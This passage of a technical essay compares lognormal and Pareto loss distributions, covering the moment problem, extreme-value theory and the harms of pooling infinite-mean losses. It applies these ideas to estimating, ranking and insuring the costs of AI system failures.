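A lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed in the sense that its upper tail falls more slowly than any exponential, but all its moments are finite and its tail has no fixed index. On a log-log plot of exceedance probability against size, a power law is a straight line with slope −α, while a lognormal curves downward. For a lognormal with σ = 1.5, the slope is −1.8 at the 99% quantile, −2.2 at the 99.9% quantile and −3.3 at the loss that one incident in a million exceeds.

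### A reversal that testing would miss

The wide system from the earlier examples has lognormal costs with a median of $1,000 and σ = 1.5. Suppose another system's costs have the same median but follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5.

| Share of incidents above the quantile | Lognormal: quantile | Pareto: quantile | Lognormal: expected shortfall | Pareto: expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
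| 1 in 100 | $32,800 | $13,600 | $63,000 | $40,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $103,000 | $63,000 | $172,000 | $189,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $265,000 | $292,000 | $408,000 | $877,000 |
| 1 in a million | $1.25 million | $6.30 million | $1.76 million | $18.9 million |

The quantiles cross at about $230,000, a cost that each system exceeds in roughly one incident in 7,000. In a test of 1,000 incidents, the Pareto system will usually have lower 90% and 99% quantiles than the lognormal one. Even its worst incident will be smaller about two times in three. But over a million incidents, the median cost of the largest incident is about $8.0 million for the Pareto system and $1.4 million for the lognormal one.

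The Pareto system is better for some people because its mean cost is $1,890, compared with $3,080 for the lognormal system. An owner who adds up the costs of a million incidents would almost certainly pay less with the Pareto system, despite its infinite variance. An insurer would also prefer it at any deductible below about $70,000, but would prefer the lognormal system above that. With a deductible of $1 million, the insurer would pay an average of about $32 per incident for the Pareto system and 87 cents for the lognormal one. So the reversal matters to those harmed mainly by the largest losses, such as a reinsurer or the public.

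### Equal means and equal variances

Two systems with the same mean and variance can still carry very different risks of disaster. Suppose a volatile system costs either nothing or $2,000 per incident, with equal chance. A brittle system costs $990 per incident, except that one incident in 10,000 costs $101,000. Both have a mean and a standard deviation of $1,000, to within about 0.01%. A test of 1,000 incidents has a 90% chance of including none of the brittle system's $101,000 incidents. The brittle system would then appear to cost $990 every time, slightly less than the volatile system's mean.

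The disaster can be as large as one likes. For any probability $q$, a loss has a mean and variance of exactly 1 if it takes these two values:

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}} \ \text{ with probability } 1-q, \qquad 1+\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}} \ \text{ with probability } q.$$

With $q$ at one in a million, the disaster is about 1,001 times the mean. The mean and standard deviation still limit how likely a disaster of a given size can be. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability of a loss at least $d$ standard deviations above the mean is at most $1/(1+d^2)$. But the two-value loss reaches this limit, so an evaluator who knows only the mean and standard deviation can't rule that loss out.

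The third moment would distinguish the volatile system from the brittle one, because it reflects how lopsided a distribution is. One might therefore hope that a long enough list of moments would describe any distribution. In 1963 the statistician C. C. Heyde showed that this fails for the lognormal, with an example that Lin (2017), in *Recent Developments on the Moment Problem*, reproduces. Let $f$ be the density of a lognormal with μ = 0 and σ = 1, and multiply it by

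$$1+\varepsilon\sin(2\pi\ln x), \qquad -1\le\varepsilon\le 1.$$

This adds ripples to the density without making it negative. The change in the $k$th moment is

$$\varepsilon\int_0^\infty x^k f(x)\sin(2\pi\ln x)\,dx = \varepsilon\,e^{k^2/2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(y)\sin(2\pi y)\,dy = 0.$$

Substituting $y = \ln x - k$ and completing the square produces the factor $e^{k^2/2}$. Because $k$ is a whole number, the shift moves the sine wave by whole periods and leaves it unchanged. The normal density φ is symmetric, so the positive and negative halves of the sine wave cancel. Setting $k = 0$ shows that the total probability is still 1. *Ten Lectures on the Moment Problem* (2020) traces the example to the mathematician T. J. Stieltjes in 1894.

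The ripples change the probability that a loss passes a danger line. For a line at $e^2$, or about 7.4, the probability is 3.1% with ε = 1 and 1.5% with ε = −1, though both distributions have the same mean, variance and higher moments. Real losses are unlikely to have ripples of exactly this form, so the example shows only that moments describe heavy-tailed losses poorly. The problem doesn't arise for grades from 0 to 100. According to Lin's survey, moments determine a distribution if $e^{tX}$ has a finite mean for all $t$ near zero, and every bounded quantity meets this condition.

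### Extreme-value theory

Quantiles and exceedance probabilities avoid the difficulty with moments, but estimating them far into the tail requires extrapolation. Extreme-value theory provides a general form for doing this. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the largest of many independent draws from one distribution. If that maximum, suitably rescaled, has a limiting distribution at all, the limit belongs to one of three classes:

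- *Fréchet*, for power-law tails.
- *Gumbel*, for many thinner tails, including the normal, exponential and lognormal. Jones and colleagues relied on this class to forecast the worst query.
- *Weibull*, for many quantities with a finite upper limit, such as a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

A related theorem describes all the losses above a high threshold $u$, not just the largest. For most common distributions, the excess over $u$ approximately follows a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

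$$P(X-u>y \mid X>u) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here β sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives a power law with tail index 1/ξ, ξ = 0 gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail with an upper limit. In the *peaks-over-thresholds* method, an analyst chooses $u$, fits ξ and β to the excesses, and multiplies the fitted probability by the share of all losses above $u$. Angell and colleagues also drew on extreme-value theory to predict risk on unseen queries, but a query's probability of harm cannot exceed 1, so the distribution of these probabilities has no heavy tail.

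The approximation improves as the threshold rises, but only slowly for a lognormal. The limiting value of ξ is zero for any lognormal, but a fit to the wide system's costs above their 99% quantile would give a ξ of about 0.4, the same as for a power law with a tail index of about 2.5. An analyst who relied on this fit would overestimate the chance of much larger losses.

The *Hill estimator* is a common way to estimate the tail index α directly. It takes the $k$ largest losses, averages the logarithms of their ratios to the smallest of the $k$, and inverts the result. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the top 1% to 5% of the data. The standard error is about α/√k, so if the estimate is 1.1, it takes about 480 tail losses to place it two standard errors above 1 and so establish that the mean is finite. If those losses are the top 5%, the full data set must contain nearly 10,000 incidents.

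### Lognormal or power law?

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, developed a more careful test. They fit a power law above a cutoff chosen from the data, then generate many artificial data sets from that power law and refit each one. If at most 10% of the artificial data sets fit worse than the real data do, they reject the power law. Otherwise, they compare it with other distributions by how probable each makes the data.

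They applied the method to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws, including deaths in terrorist attacks, the sizes of blackouts and the populations of cities. The power law was plausible for 17 of them. But they could rule out the lognormal for only one, the sizes of web downloads, and they ruled out the power law there too. In tests on artificial data, samples of 100 or fewer from lognormal and exponential distributions typically passed the test for a power law.

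The difference matters when an analyst extrapolates. Clauset and colleagues warn that two curves can be indistinguishable within the data and still give enormously different predictions for rare events. If an analyst fits a lognormal through the median and the 99% quantile of the Pareto system, the fit predicts that one incident in a million will cause a loss above about $206,000. The true figure is $6.3 million. Estimates of 99% time horizons are similarly sensitive to the choice of curve.

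If the data can't settle the question, Clauset and colleagues recommend asking which distribution you would expect the process behind the data to produce. A product of many independent factors points to a lognormal, and other mechanisms produce power laws.

### Sharing losses can make them worse

Insurance normally works because sharing many independent losses makes each member's cost more predictable. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proved that sharing independent Pareto losses with infinite means makes every member worse off. Each member's share of the pool is more likely than an unshared loss to exceed any given amount above the minimum.

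The proof is short for two owners who split their losses equally. Suppose each loss has a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1, so it exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x$. Each owner pays the average of the two losses. If either loss reaches $2x-1$, the average is at least $x$, because the other loss is at least 1. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$\frac{2}{2x-1}-\frac{1}{(2x-1)^2}=\frac{4x-3}{(2x-1)^2}>\frac{1}{x}.$$

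The inequality holds for every $x$ above 1 because $x(4x-3)$ exceeds $(2x-1)^2$ by $x-1$. Sharing halves what an owner pays for each loss but doubles the number of losses the owner helps cover. With a tail this heavy, the increase in frequency outweighs the reduction in size. Chen and colleagues extend the proof to any number of owners, unequal shares and smaller tail indices. Their proof also covers losses that occur only after a rare triggering event, such as losses from catastrophes.

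For a large threshold, the size of the effect is easy to estimate. The average of $n$ losses passes $x$ mainly when a single loss passes $nx$, so

$$P(\text{average}>x)\approx n\,P(X>nx)=n^{1-\alpha}\,P(X>x).$$

The table shows how sharing multiplies the chance that a member pays more than some large amount.

| Members | α = 0.65 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | about 1 | 0.32 |
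| 100 | 5.0 | about 1 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 11 | about 1 | 0.03 |

With α = 1.5, the variance is infinite but sharing still helps. It helps more slowly than usual, because the error in an average of $n$ losses shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. Reducing the error tenfold takes a thousand times as many losses, compared with a hundred times as many if the variance were finite. With α = 1.1, it takes about a hundred billion times as many.

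Correlation can also have the opposite of its usual effect. Chen and Wang review results showing that, when means are infinite, stronger dependence makes the tail of the total smaller under some forms of positive dependence. In the extreme case, where all members always suffer identical losses, sharing leaves each with the same loss they would have had alone, which is better than sharing independent losses of this kind.

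The conclusion is reversed for gains. An investor choosing between independent projects whose profits have infinite-mean Pareto distributions should spread the money as widely as possible, whatever the investor's attitude to risk. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes later extensions of the result to losses that don't all have the same distribution.

Several of the ranking methods also fail when means are infinite. Expected shortfall is infinite for every such system, so it ranks them all equal. Risk-averse expected utility usually fails for the same reason. The sample mean doesn't help either, because it keeps growing with sample size. With α = 0.65, a hundred times as many incidents typically makes the average about 12 times as large. As Chen and Wang note, quantiles are always finite and first-order dominance still works, but first-order dominance leaves many pairs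 unranked.

### A proposed reason for AI losses to follow a power law

Perrier (2025) argues in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* that losses can have a Pareto-like tail when a randomly varying control parameter $r$ crosses a critical value $r_c$. The parameter could be the computing power used in training or the intensity of an attack. Below $r_c$, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above it, the system jumps to a different state and the loss depends on the size of the jump.

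The argument works if the jump becomes infinitely large as $r$ approaches $r_c$ from above. Suppose the loss is $Y=(r-r_c)^{-s}$ for some positive $s$. Then $Y$ exceeds $y$ exactly when $r$ is above $r_c$ by less than $y^{-1/s}$. If $r$ has an ordinary continuous density $f$ that is positive at $r_c$, then

$$P(Y>y)\approx f(r_c)\,y^{-1/s}.$$

This is a power law with tail index $1/s$, even though nothing about $r$ itself is heavy-tailed. (Perrier's own equation has $r$ exceeding $r_c$ by more than a margin that shrinks as $y$ grows. That can't be right when the jump is largest at the threshold, because the probability of exceeding $y$ would then rise with $y$.)

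Perrier's worked example doesn't meet the condition. Its jump is proportional to $\sqrt{r-r_c}$, so it grows gradually from zero as $r$ rises above the threshold $r_c$. If the loss is proportional to the jump, the loss exceeds a large $y$ only when $r$ exceeds $r_c$ by an amount proportional to $y^2$. The loss then has a power-law tail only if $r$ has one. If $r$ is normally distributed, the loss has an even thinner tail than a normal distribution.

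Suppose $r$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so it has a 1% chance of exceeding a threshold of 0.99. If the loss above the threshold is $1/(r-0.99)$, it has a tail index of 1 and an infinite mean. If the loss is instead $\sqrt{r-0.99}$, it can never exceed 0.1.

Many physical systems that pass a tipping point jump a large but finite distance to a new state. An AI system that behaved like this would cause rare disasters of roughly constant size, as the brittle system does, and its losses would not follow a power law. Perrier's argument therefore gives a condition under which AI losses would have a power-law tail, but no evidence that any real AI system meets it.

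Concentration among AI providers may be a more plausible mechanism. Chen and Wang list firm sizes among the quantities with a tail index of about 1. If the number of customers per AI provider had a similar tail, and a failure at a randomly chosen provider cost each of its customers the same amount, the total loss would have that tail index too. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* similarly notes that losses from the failure of a shared model have no clear maximum, because the number of insured customers keeps growing.

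### What the loss data show

Cyber losses are probably the closest available comparison. Chen and Wang cite two studies that put the tail index of these losses between 0.6 and 0.7, and *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also estimated values below 1 across business sectors, using losses from 2008 to 2020. But *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) estimated 1.24, with a margin of 0.025, and concluded that cyber risk as a whole is insurable because its mean is finite.

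In a Pareto distribution with α = 0.65, about one loss in 90 is more than a thousand times the minimum, compared with about one in 5,000 when α = 1.24.

Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) applied several estimators to the same data and got significantly different answers. It also raises the possibility that the way databases record losses contributes to the apparent heavy tails. This could easily happen if large incidents are more likely to be reported. For example, if the chance of a report grew with the square root of the loss, a true tail index of 1.15 would appear as 0.65, so a finite mean would look infinite.

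Some published fits are also weaker than they seem. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) studied losses from attacks on blockchain systems, where fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the total. It reports a power law with an exponent of about 1.33 and cites a goodness-of-fit test with p < 0.001 as confirmation. But a small p-value in such a test is evidence against the proposed distribution, and Clauset and colleagues would reject a power law with that result. The concentration of losses in a few incidents doesn't by itself establish a power law.

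Data on AI incidents are not yet good enough for a similar analysis. *RiskNet* (2026) grouped news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and found a power law with an exponent of about 2.53, but the exponent describes the number of reports per incident. An embarrassing chatbot answer can attract more coverage than an expensive failure. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which rates the severity of ten kinds of harm. These ratings are ordered categories, which show that one harm is worse than another but not how many times worse, so they can't be used to estimate a tail index.

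Insurance researchers have therefore borrowed evidence from other fields. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) checks its scale of losses against known events, from small customer-service disputes to a payment-system disruption costing billions of dollars. It cautions that these events support the range of losses but not their frequency among AI agents. According to *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), there have been too few AI catastrophes to estimate directly how AI losses depend on one another in a catastrophe, so comparisons such as cloud outages are the only way to do it.

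*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports signs that the tail is getting heavier. The rate of incidents per unit of use seems to be falling, but the largest losses seem to be growing as companies use AI for more consequential work. The paper concludes that losses could become heavy-tailed if developers and users do little to control extreme risks. This warning is reasonable, but a rising maximum is weak evidence about the tail index. Under any distribution without an upper limit, the largest loss on record tends to grow with the number of incidents.

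*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends calculating tail measures only when there is a defensible loss distribution. Otherwise, it recommends reporting stress scenarios, such as the failure of a component that many systems share. Reporting stress scenarios seems to be the right approach for most AI losses at present.

### Does a cap on losses solve the problem?

One objection to infinite-mean models is that real losses can't be infinite, because the world has a finite amount of money. Chen and Wang accept this but argue that the models can still fit the data better than the alternatives. They also warn that if losses are capped, the results can depend on where the cap is set.

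For a Pareto loss with minimum θ, the mean when any loss above $M$ counts as $M$ is

$$\operatorname{E}[\min(X,M)]=\theta+\int_\theta^M\left(\frac{\theta}{x}\right)^{\alpha}dx.$$

The table applies this to Pareto losses with a minimum of $1,000 and compares them with the lognormal system.

| Cap on a single loss | Pareto, α = 0.65 | Pareto, α = 1 | Pareto, α = 1.24 | Lognormal, σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
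| $1 million | $30,200 | $7,900 | $4,400 | $3,080 |
| $1 billion | $358,000 | $14,800 | $5,000 | $3,080 |
| $1 trillion | $4.03 million | $21,700 | $5,100 | $3,080 |
| No cap | infinite | infinite | $5,200 | $3,080 |

The cap hardly affects the lognormal mean and has little effect on the mean when α = 1.24. When α = 0.65, raising the cap from $1 million to $1 billion makes the mean about 12 times as large. A system that always cost $100,000 per incident would be more expensive than the α = 0.65 system under the $1 million cap and much cheaper under the $1 billion cap. An analyst could therefore reverse the ranking by changing the cap, which is an assumption about losses that nobody has observed.

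A finite mean can still be very hard to estimate. Under the $1 billion cap with α = 0.65, about one incident in 8,000 reaches the cap, and these incidents account for 35% of the mean. The cap would satisfy the bounded-outcomes condition in Nitsure and colleagues' dominance test, but a sample of 1,000 incidents would probably contain none that reached the cap.

Capping losses restores the benefit of sharing them if the pool is large enough. Suppose each member of a pool can afford to pay $1 million and no single loss can exceed $1 billion. In a pool of 100, one loss of $100 million exhausts everyone's reserves, and members are about five times as likely to run out of money as they would be alone. In a pool of more than 1,000, no single loss can exhaust the reserves.

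The right cap also depends on who bears the loss. An insurer can limit its payment in the policy, and a company's owners usually can't lose more than they have invested, but customers or the public bear any damage above those limits. A regulator who used the company's cap to compare two AI systems would leave out the part of the tail that falls on other people.
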